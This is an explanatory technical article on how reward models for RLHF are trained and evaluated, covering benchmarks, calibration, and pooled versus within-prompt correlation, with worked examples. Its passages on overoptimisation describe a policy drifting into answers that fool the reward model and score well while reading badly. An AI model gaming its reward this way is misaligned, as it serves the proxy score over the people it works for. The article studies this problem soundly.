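# Evaluating reward models: measures of information and measures of correlation

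## What does a reward model do, and what must an evaluation of it predict?

A reward model stands in for human judgement by scoring a language model's answer or picking the better of two answers. Developers need one because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, while most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. The reward model learns from many thousands of these choices. Its scores then guide the policy, which is the language model that developers train or sample from, treated as a probability distribution over its possible answers to a prompt. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

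A policy in training produces far more answers than people could read, so a flaw in the reward model can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. Developers therefore want to evaluate the reward model beforehand. The evaluation is useful only if it predicts how good the policy's answers will be after developers use the reward model's scores.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry formula

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which a rater has chosen as better. Raters can also rank longer lists, which are then broken into pairs. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, they ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. A pair normally records which answer the rater preferred, but not by how much. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta tried adding the strength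 of the preference to the training of Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after the gains shrank.

To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%, that a rater prefers A. A gap of 3 points would give 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between scores.

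Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). If the rater in the example chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31 and the correction to the model is larger. Pairs contribute almost nothing when the model already scores the chosen response much higher than the rejected one.

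A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent a group of raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 points to every answer to one prompt and subtracting 5 from every answer to another would not change it. The training data therefore provide no direct basis for comparing a score of 3 on a cooking question with a score of 3 on a legal one.

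### The forms that reward models take

The scalar reward model is the oldest form still in wide use. It is a language model with a small added linear layer, the scalar head, which converts the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number. The model takes a prompt and an answer as input and outputs this number as a score, without an explanation.

A generative judge writes out its assessment before giving a verdict. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt that instructs such a judge to compare two answers, disregard their order and length, give a short explanation and finish with A, B or a tie. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to draw up its own criteria and decide which answer wins on each before naming an overall winner. Neither generative judges nor scalar models are clearly better. In their comparison, the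 best scalar model beat their judge on one standard benchmark (93.8% to 87.2%), but the judge beat the best scalar model on another designed to detect models influenced by style (75.7% to 68.3%).

A judge's written reasons may be unreliable. When Chen and colleagues rewarded a judge only for naming the right winner, its verdicts improved from 72.8% to 74.9% correct, but its decisions on the separate criteria used to justify those verdicts got worse, from 58.6% to 54.3%.

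*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) points out a more practical drawback of judges that compare two answers. They give only a relative preference, while training usually needs a separate score for each answer. Scoring against a rubric is one way to get such scores. A rubric is a list of criteria for the prompt, and a judge decides whether the answer meets each one. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), the score is the weighted share of criteria met. Suppose a medical answer should name the danger signs (weight 3), give the right dose (weight 2) and use plain language (weight 1). An answer that does everything except give the right dose scores 4/6, or 0.67.

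Mathematics and programming tasks can often use a simpler, rule-checked reward, where a program compares the answer with a known solution. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as an attempt to extend this kind of training to tasks where answers are not simply right or wrong.

### Two uses and what each demands of the scores

The simpler use is best-of-n, which samples n answers to a prompt, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. It doesn't change the policy. Selection depends only on rank, so doubling every score or compressing the scores into a narrow range makes no difference if their order stays the same. Without ties, the winner's average percentile in the reward model's ranking of everything the policy might have written is n/(n + 1), which is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16. Ties can only lower the winner's expected rank, and they can be common.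 In the experiments of *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), rounding in the stored scores left only 6 to 40% distinct values among the answers to a prompt.

In policy-gradient training, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with better-than-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. Lambert describes a variant in which "average" means the mean score of the other answers to the same prompt. Four answers with scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1 then receive credits of +1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33. As with best-of-n, adding a constant to all four scores makes no difference, but here the sizes of the gaps between scores affect the update.

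Left to itself, this process can carry the policy a long way from where it began, into text that scores well and reads badly. The usual restraint is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far a trained policy has moved from the policy it started as. For one prompt,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

where π(y) is the probability that the trained policy gives answer y, π_ref(y) is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting policy, and the sum runs over all answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If the starting policy chose evenly between two answers and the trained one picks the first 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 (in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Training then maximises the average score minus λ times this divergence, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert counts this as the most popular restraint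 in RLHF as of 2026, although developers who train on rule-checked rewards often switch it off.

The policy that exactly maximises the penalised objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/λ), then rescales the results to sum to one. With λ = 0.5, a lead of one point multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the lower by about 7.4, while a lead of a tenth of a point multiplies them by about 1.2. Best-of-n, by contrast, picks the highest-scoring answer regardless of the size of its lead.

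The two uses also differ in how far they move from the original policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) stresses that a best-of-n answer is always one the original policy wrote. An absurd answer that fools the reward model therefore does harm only if it is among the n samples. If each answer has a one in ten thousand chance of being absurd in this way, that happens in about 0.16% of draws of sixteen. In policy-gradient training, such an answer need only appear occasionally over a long run, and each time it does, the update makes it more likely. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and still only 10 for n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable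 gain. It also cautioned against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, because a policy can change a great deal in ways that don't affect reward.

A reward model used for best-of-n has to rank the right answer first among those the existing policy writes, but the order of the rest doesn't matter. For policy-gradient training, it has to give clearly different scores to the answers the policy is likely to give, and it has to stay reliable as those answers become less like anything the raters saw. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n but can make policy-gradient training arbitrarily slow. According to the analysis in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), some wrong rankings do no harm to policy-gradient training, and a few even help it.

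Less commonly, developers use a reward model to pick the best examples from a large pool of training data. This requires scores to be comparable across prompts, which the training loss does not ensure. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) reports a case where the model that was best at ranking answers within a prompt selected a worse set of data than another model whose average score for each prompt was right.

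### Gold reward and proxy reward

Evaluating a reward model assumes that there is some true quality, called the gold reward, that its scores should track. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, which the policy is trained to maximise instead. Lambert warns that even a nearly perfectly trained reward model is at best correlated with how useful the final policy is. If training pushes the proxy reward too far, the gold reward can level off or fall, which is called overoptimisation.

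Observing this requires measuring the gold reward repeatedly during training. Human raters are too expensive for that, because the effects are small and each measurement needs many labels. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They could then optimise a policy against a proxy and measure the policy's gold score at any point. Razin and colleagues used a similar setup with a public reward model as the gold standard, and the arrangement has become standard.

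Using a simulated rater makes the measurements more precise but less realistic. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the simulated rater always preferred the answer with the higher gold score, whereas people disagree with one another and with themselves. The gold and proxy models also shared an architecture, so the experiments would not reveal a weakness common to both. The general shape of such results probably carries over to human judgement, but the exact numbers may well not.

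### Three kinds of evaluation

Agreement measures compare scores with preferences directly. The most common is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that the reference label marks as better. Others are correlation coefficients, which range from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two quantities rise and fall together.

Information measures quantify how much an observer can learn about the preferences from the scores, whatever form the relation takes. The main one is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another. A reward model that ranked every pair backwards would have an accuracy of zero, but anyone who knew of the reversal could recover every preference from its scores.

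An outcome test uses the reward model for training or selection and measures the gold reward of the result, so no prediction is needed. Experiments without a gold reward use scores on ordinary tests of ability instead. The amount of computation depends heavily on how the reward model is used. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) could test 113 reward models with best-of-16 selection because all of them chose from the same set of answers, but it tested only 17 with policy-gradient training, which needs a new run for each reward model. The result of an outcome test also depends on the starting policy, the prompts and the training settings, which is a reason to follow the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) in examining the reward itself as well as the resulting policy.

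"Correlation" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean the correlation between scores and human judgements, answer by answer. Gehrmann (2025) uses it this way in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, where language models acting as judges reached correlations of 0.42 to 0.50 with people who had marked whether a summary was faithful to its article. The word can also describe a comparison in which each data point is an entire reward model. Malik and colleagues, for example, report a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' benchmark scores and their best-of-n results. "Validation correlation" is a clearer name for this second meaning. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports validation rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with the results of policy-gradient training. The two kinds of figure are not comparable, because a benchmark could rank a set of reward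 models perfectly, for a validation correlation of 1, even if every one of them agreed only weakly with human raters.

"Informative" is also ambiguous. In information theory, a score is informative if it reduces uncertainty about the gold reward. People who train policies tend to mean that the score separates the answers their policy currently gives, so that the policy has something to learn from. Reward variance measures this separation as the spread of scores over the answers a given policy is likely to produce to one prompt. A reward model might always distinguish dangerous medical advice from sound advice, yet give no training signal to a policy whose answers are all sound and all score 0.8. Conversely, a judge that scored answers by coin toss would separate them but provide no information about their quality. *RAR²* (2026), from a team at Tencent, addresses this second problem by having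 the judge apply each criterion to the same answer several times. In training on medical conversations, verdicts were unstable for more than 40% of the criteria, which a single verdict per answer could not have exposed.

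## How is agreement with human preferences measured?

Every agreement measure compares a reward model's scores for a set of answers with reference judgements of how good those answers are. The measures differ in how much of this information they use. Pairwise accuracy uses only which of two answers is ranked higher, while Pearson correlation uses the exact value of every score. The reference judgement is a person's vote on some benchmarks and a program's check that the answer is correct on others.

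### One prompt, five answers

Suppose a prompt has five answers with these gold rewards and scores.

| Answer | Gold reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 1 |
| E | 2 | −5 |

Five answers form ten pairs. The reward model wrongly ranks B above A but orders the other nine pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 90%.

Best-of-four accuracy is the share of four-answer sets in which the best answer gets the highest score. Dropping each of the five answers in turn gives five such sets. The reward model picks correctly when A or B is missing and fails in the other three sets, so its accuracy is 40%. If it had swapped D and E instead, pairwise accuracy would still be 90%, but best-of-four accuracy would be 100%.

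Pearson correlation measures how closely scores and gold rewards follow a straight line. With s for the scores, g for the gold rewards and a bar for the average,

r = Σ(s − s̄)(g − ḡ) / √( Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(g − ḡ)² ) = 38 / √(50 × 40) = 0.85.

Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks instead of the values, which gives 0.90. Kendall correlation is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80. Without ties, Kendall correlation is always twice the pairwise accuracy, minus one, so on a single prompt the two measures always rank reward models in the same order.

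If B's score rises from 4 to 14, the order stays the same, so only Pearson changes, falling to 0.67. Best-of-n would still pick B, but policy-gradient training would push much harder towards it, and the other measures don't reflect that. Pearson's weakness is that it penalises a perfect ranking if the scores rise along a curve. Scores of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 for A to E would get every pair right but have a Pearson correlation of only 0.93.

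Papers differ in how they handle ties. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) counts a pair as correct only if the better answer scores strictly higher, so a tied score is an error. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) leaves out pairs that the human rater called a tie. If the reward model above had given A and B the same score, its accuracy would be 90% under the *RM-Bench* rule and 95% under a rule that gives tied scores half credit.

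Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to score three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one scored 4.48, a copy with one wrong word ("entanglement" for "superposition") scored 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong copy scored 4.66. The first comparison counts as fully correct, even though the Bradley–Terry formula converts a lead of 0.01 into only a 50.2% probability that the correct explanation is preferred.

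### The main benchmarks

*RewardBench*, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, was the first public benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts in four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), each with a chosen and a rejected answer, and measures pairwise accuracy. In its specially built comparisons, the rejected answer has a subtle but checkable fault, such as a bug or a false statement. The benchmark is now mostly of historical interest because scores on it are close to saturation, as *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes.

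The builders of early benchmarks often saved money by taking the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. Liu and colleagues pointed out that a reward model could then do well by recognising the strong model's style. Their benchmark, RM-Bench, mostly takes both answers from the same model, GPT-4o. For chat prompts, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into good answers. For mathematics and code, they sampled repeatedly until they had one right and one wrong answer.

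Each of the 1,327 prompts has a right and a wrong answer, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. This gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Normal" accuracy covers the three in which the styles match, "easy" accuracy the three in which the right answer has the more elaborate style, and "hard" accuracy the three in which the wrong answer does. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that an older 27-billion-parameter reward model scored 88.9% on easy comparisons, 71.9% on normal ones and 42.1% on hard ones, where guessing would score about 50%.

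RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Most come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so a random choice is right 25% of the time. The six domains are factuality, precise instruction following (for example, "Answer without the letter u"), mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. The reference labels mostly record correctness. In the factuality domain, for instance, two language models separately checked whether an answer was accurate, and their verdicts had to match.

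The ties domain consists of questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model earns credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and for leaving a wider gap between right and wrong answers than between its highest- and lowest-scored right answers. No other part of the benchmark counts the size of gaps. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so each of the 102 ties prompts has nearly five times the weight of each of the 495 focus prompts.

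Picking the right answer from four is harder than picking it from two, even for the same reward model on the same questions. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 87.6% on RewardBench 2 and 95.0% on the pairs made from it. If errors against the three wrong answers were independent, 95.0% on pairs would give 0.95³, or 85.7%, so most of the difference comes from having to beat three wrong answers instead of one. Choosing from four also leaves more room for strong reward models' scores to differ.

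Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), by Frick and colleagues, is the benchmark closest to ordinary use. Its first part has 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote. The votes come from 6,120 people and cover 20 models and more than 121 languages. The second part has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers from a single language model, as in training or best-of-n. These prompts come from five existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, so a program can mark every answer right or wrong. The researchers dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of answers were right.

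PPE reports 12 metrics. Seven use the human votes:

- pairwise accuracy
- Spearman and Kendall correlation between the reward model's ranking of the 20 language models and the human ranking
- Pearson correlation between the two tables of win rates
- three measures of confidence, including the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes

The other five use the correctness labels. One is pairwise accuracy, and another is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. The remaining three come from a best-of-n curve with n from 1 to 32: its highest point, its end point and its squared distance from perfect selection.

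### Current scores

| Benchmark | Chance | Highest score | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50% | 97.8% | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, experimental version |
| RewardBench 2 | 25% | 90.7% | OpenRS with Qwen3-235B |
| RM-Bench | 50% | 96.0% | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, experimental version |
| PPE, human votes | 50% | 79.8% | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, experimental version |
| PPE, correctness | 50% | 87.2% | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, experimental version |

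The Skywork figures come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* and are for a scalar model. OpenRS, from *Open Rubric System* (2026), is a generative judge that writes a rubric for each pair of answers and then applies it. It scored 90.7%, higher than any reward model in the tables of *Skywork-Reward-V2* and *CLM-as-a-Judge*. A variant that scored answers one at a time, as most training requires, got 86.1%, slightly below the Skywork model's 86.5%.

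Reward models have improved quickly since 2024. The best one in the original PPE results averaged 69% on the correctness pairs. On RM-Bench, the experimental Skywork model now gets 93.5% of the hard comparisons right. Precise instruction following remains a weakness. On RewardBench 2, the same model scores 99.2% in the focus domain but only 67.8% in precise instruction following.

Small differences between scores from different papers mean little. One older Skywork model has an RM-Bench score of 64.7% in *Skywork-Reward-V2* and 72.1% in *Open Rubric System*, a larger gap than the one between the current leaders. The PPE score of 82.3% for OpenRS is also not comparable with Skywork's 79.8%, because it comes from a Chinese subset of about 1,200 pairs in which the OpenRS developers had flagged labels they considered wrong.

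The benchmarks can also rank reward models differently. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron beats a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model on RewardBench 2 (76.7% to 68.3%) but loses to it on PPE's human votes (64.2% to 67.6%). Only outcome tests can show whether any of these scores predicts the quality of a trained policy.

### Agreement on answers and agreement on models

Each vote in PPE records which two language models wrote the answers, so a reward model's choices can also be used to rank the 20 models. This ranking can agree closely with the human ranking even when the reward model's agreement with humans on single answers is mediocre. Machine translation researchers have long reported the two kinds of agreement separately, as segment-level agreement (on individual translations) and system-level agreement (on whole translation systems).

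Averaging explains the difference. Suppose people prefer model X's answer to model Y's in 60% of comparisons, and a reward model matches the human choice 70% of the time and errs at random. It will then prefer X in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of comparisons. Over 1,600 comparisons, about as many as each model has in PPE, the standard error of that figure is about 1.2 percentage points. The reward model will therefore almost certainly rank X above Y, even though it gets 30% of individual comparisons wrong.

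A reward model that scores long answers too highly will overrate models that write long answers, no matter how many comparisons it makes, because errors in the same direction do not average out.

System-level agreement suits a judge that ranks finished models, for instance on a leaderboard. For best-of-n and policy-gradient training, the relevant measure is agreement on individual answers to the same prompt, because a correlation calculated across many prompts can be high even when the reward model chooses badly among the answers to each one.

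Good agreement with human preferences on one task may not carry over to a closely related one. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, on pairs of translations of similar quality. From English to Chinese, it picked the translation that people had rated higher in 86% of pairs, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. From Chinese to English, it did so in only 59%, compared with 77% for GPT-4o.

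### Calibration and preference strength

A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Among pairs where the Bradley–Terry formula gives one answer an 80% chance of being preferred, people should prefer that answer 80% of the time. Doubling every score turns a 73% prediction into an 88% one but leaves accuracy and all three correlations unchanged, so a reward model can be badly overconfident without it showing in any of these measures.

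The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It groups predictions of similar probability, finds the difference in each group between the average predicted probability and the fraction of predictions that were correct, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. If a reward model predicts the human preference with 90% confidence for 100 pairs and is right on 80, and with 60% confidence for another 100 and is right on 60, the error is (0.10 + 0)/2 = 0.05.

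In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They converted each model's scores for the four answers into probabilities that each answer was the right one, leaving out the ties domain. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated, but some did well on one measure and less well on the other. The link between accuracy and calibration was strongest for focus and safety and weakest for mathematics and precise instruction following. The researchers suggest that quality in the first two domains is a matter of degree, while in the other two a tiny mistake can make an answer entirely wrong, which is hard for a confidence estimate to anticipate.

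A reward model can be well calibrated and still be useless for choosing between answers. If it gave each of the four answers a 25% chance every time, its calibration error would be zero. Overconfidence matters less when it is uniform. Doubling all scores has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving the KL penalty λ, so a developer can undo it by adjusting λ. But no single λ can correct a reward model that is overconfident about mathematics and underconfident about safety.

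It is useful to know when a reward model is unsure. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that produces a spread of possible scores for each answer. Excluding the 30% of helpfulness pairs on which the model was least certain raised its accuracy from 80.8% to 88.1%.

A good reward model would also reflect the strength of preferences. If a rater slightly prefers A to B and strongly prefers B to C, the model would leave a larger gap between the scores of B and C. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Pearson distance correlation to test this separately from whether the answers are in the right order. It is the Pearson correlation, across pairs of answers, between the absolute difference in gold reward and the absolute difference in score. In the five-answer example, A and E differ by 8 in both gold reward and score, which counts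 in the reward model's favour. D and E differ by 2 in gold reward but by 6 in score, which counts against it. The correlation over all ten pairs is 0.57.

Reversing the sign of every score would leave that 0.57 unchanged, while pairwise accuracy would drop to 10%. Kaufmann and colleagues intend this, and offer the measure as a supplement to accuracy. Unlike calibration error, it also stays the same if all scores are multiplied by a positive constant. However, it requires gold rewards, which real preference data do not contain. Outside simulations, researchers must use rough substitutes for preference strength, such as how quickly a rater decided or how many raters agreed.

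### The ceiling set by human disagreement

No reward model can match every rater when the raters contradict one another. Wang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of only about 63% for Anthropic-HH, an early public collection of preference pairs. They also examined data in which several people had judged the same answers. In MultiPref, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 45.6% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings on a scale from 0 to 4 differed by at least two points in 43.5% of cases. Raters agreed far more about harm, with fully consistent judgements on 87.1% of the MultiPref examples.

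The highest accuracy a reward model can reach on human preference labels can exceed the rate at which raters agree with each other. If a share m of raters prefers the more popular answer in a pair, the best possible reward model picks that answer and matches a randomly chosen rater with probability m. Two random raters agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². An agreement rate of 63% could mean that m is about 75% for every pair, which would put the ceiling on accuracy at about 75%. It could also mean that raters are unanimous on 26% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, which would put the ceiling at 63%. The true ceiling lies between these extremes, so a reward model with 70% accuracy on such labels may be close to the best possible.

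Even when language models match human labels about as often as raters agree with one another, a better metric may still be possible. In Gehrmann's test of summary faithfulness, human raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, and the language models matched the human labels in 70% to 74% of cases. But a metric trained on human ratings of this kind reached a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.50 for the best language model.

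Developers can raise the ceiling on measured agreement by collecting several votes per pair and using the majority as the label. They can also remove most of this limit by testing only answers that a program or an expert can check, as RewardBench 2 largely does, but the test then leaves out matters of taste. Neither solution helps where people have good reasons to disagree. In 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases, the same answer received both high and low marks for helpfulness, and the average of those marks may not match anyone's opinion.

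### The case for accuracy

Pairwise accuracy remains the default, despite what it leaves out, because it needs only comparisons, which developers already collect for training. Pearson correlation needs a gold reward for each answer, and Pearson distance correlation also needs the gaps between those rewards to be meaningful.

Accuracy also works for every kind of reward model. A generative judge that only names a winner has no scores to correlate, but we can count how often it agrees with the human preference as easily as we can for a scalar model. Like the training loss, accuracy does not change when a constant is added to all scores for one prompt, so it does not penalise a reward model for an offset that training leaves undetermined.

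Measuring agreement also takes little compute. Running a scalar model on all of PPE's human pairs requires about 32,000 scorings and no policy training. The margin of error is easy to calculate, which is worth doing for small subsets. With the 160 prompts in RewardBench 2's precise instruction following domain, a score of 66% has a margin of error of about 7 points.

Finally, accuracy distinguishes a reward model that reliably prefers the worse answer, which has a low accuracy such as 10%, from one that guesses, which has an accuracy of about 50%. The first is much more dangerous because training moves a policy towards whatever scores higher.

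## Why can a reward model agree well overall and still choose badly between answers to one prompt?

Language models answer some prompts much better than others. Most answers to "What is the capital of France?" are good, while most answers to an obscure question about tax law are poor. A reward model can therefore correlate highly with the gold reward by giving high scores to every answer about France and low scores to every answer about tax law. Those scores don't help in best-of-n selection, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

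### Prompt averages and remainders

Suppose a reward model scores three answers to an easy prompt and three to a hard one.

| Prompt | Answer | Gold reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 9 | 7 |
| Easy | B | 8 | 8 |
| Easy | C | 7 | 9 |
| Hard | D | 3 | 1 |
| Hard | E | 2 | 2 |
| Hard | F | 1 | 3 |

The pooled correlation, calculated over all six answers, is 0.86. Yet the reward model gives its highest score to the worst answer to each prompt, so selecting the highest-scoring answer would fail for both prompts.

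Each number is the average for its prompt plus a remainder. In both columns, the averages are 8 for the easy prompt and 2 for the hard one, so they agree perfectly. The remainders are +1, 0 and −1 for the gold reward but −1, 0 and +1 for the score. The correlation between the remainders is the within-prompt correlation, which here is −1.

The law of total covariance shows how the two parts combine. With s for the score, g for the gold reward and x for the prompt,

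Cov(s, g) = Cov(E[s | x], E[g | x]) + E[Cov(s, g | x)].

The first term on the right is the covariance of the prompt averages, and the second is the average covariance among answers to the same prompt. In the example these are 9 and −0.67, which sum to 8.33. Both columns have a variance of 9.67, so the correlation is 8.33/9.67, or 0.86.

The same split can be written with correlations:

r_pooled = r_between × √(B_s × B_g) + r_within × √(W_s × W_g).

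B is the share of a quantity's variance that comes from differences between prompt averages, and W is the share that comes from differences among answers to the same prompt. In the example, B is 93% and W is 7%. With these shares and prompt averages, the pooled correlation must be between 0.86 and 1, however well or badly the reward model ranks the answers to each prompt.

The pooled correlation can also be misleadingly low. If we subtract 5 from every score for the easy prompt and add 5 to every score for the hard one, the correlation falls from 0.86 to −0.99, but the reward model's choices and its training loss don't change.

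Machine translation researchers have separate names for these measures. According to *Ties Matter* (2023), "No-Grouping" correlates all translation scores together, while "Group-by-Item" calculates a correlation for each source sentence and averages the results. (Subtracting prompt averages and then correlating the remainders is slightly different, because it gives more weight to prompts whose answers vary widely in score.) The field's 2024 evaluation campaign included a deliberately useless metric that used only the source text. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) explains that this metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it cannot choose between them. It can still have a positive pooled correlation if it gives lower scores to sentences that are harder to translate.

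Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem if both answers in each pair respond to the same prompt, as they do on the main reward model benchmarks. The problem is greatest for judges that score each answer out of 100, because correlation is a natural way to check those scores.

### What a correlation of 0.47 was worth

The most detailed measurement of this gap comes from Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four answers to each. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote three of the answers, one of them with different instructions, and a Llama model with 405 billion parameters wrote the fourth. By Landesberg's account, GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. The gold reward was a quality score between 0 and 1 for each answer, taken from an earlier data release.

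The main outcome was recovery, the share of the possible gain from selection that the judge achieves:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best answer − random pick),

where each term is an average gold reward over all prompts. If four answers have gold rewards of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick gets 0.74 on average. A judge that always finds the best answer has a recovery of 100%. One that gives all four the same score has to pick at random, so its recovery is 0%.

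| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pooled correlation | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Recovery | 21.0% |
| Top-1 accuracy (judge picks the best answer) | 31.6% |

Choosing at random would give a top-1 accuracy of 25%, so the judge was only slightly better than chance. Its recovery was a little below 27%, the value expected from a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 in an idealised case without ties.

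Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the gold reward. By the formula above, ranking answers to the same prompt contributed 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, to the pooled correlation of 0.47. The other 0.41 came from agreement about which prompts had good answers. The pooled correlation would still have been about 0.41 if the judge had ranked the answers to each prompt at random, 0.19 if it had ranked them in exactly the wrong order, and only 0.63 if it had ranked them perfectly.

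A developer can raise the pooled correlation without improving selection. Landesberg recalibrated the scores of five other judges with a function that never reverses the order of two scores. Their pooled correlations rose by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. Recalibrating on answer length as well raised recovery by 2.6 points, mostly by breaking ties, but made the judges wrong more often when they did prefer one answer.

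### Ties and pairwise judging

The judge used only about 20 different scores and tied 66.5% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, while the gold reward tied 16.1%. When the judge gave two answers different scores, it agreed with the gold reward 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half right reduces that to 55.2%. For 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, so the final choice among them was random.

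The coarse scale explains only part of the problem. In a simulation with a fixed amount of noise, Landesberg found that rounding scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. Having the judge score each answer five times and averaging the results cut the share of prompts with a tied top score from 99% to 29% in a sample of 500, but accuracy rose by only three percentage points.

Asking the judge to compare two answers directly appeared to work much better than choosing between them based on separate scores. Landesberg compared the two methods on 7,000 pairs.

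| Method | Ties | Agreement when not tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, the separate scores were tied but the gold reward favoured one answer. Direct comparison picked a winner in 97.9% of them and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose with the difference in quality, from 66.3% for small gaps to 94.1% for large ones.

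These figures are for choosing between two answers, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer that was very easy to reject. Results for choosing among four were mixed. Combining the available comparisons for 3,741 prompts raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of those prompts had all six possible comparisons between four answers. When Landesberg collected all six, switching from separate scoring to direct comparison lowered recovery from 26.2% to 12.3% with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% with GPT-5 on 40 prompts. Direct comparison also used about twice as many tokens. These samples are small, but they give no reason to expect direct comparison to improve best-of-four selection.

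### Other judges and easier answers

Five other judges scored a shared sample of 500 prompts. None is among the strongest models now available.

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

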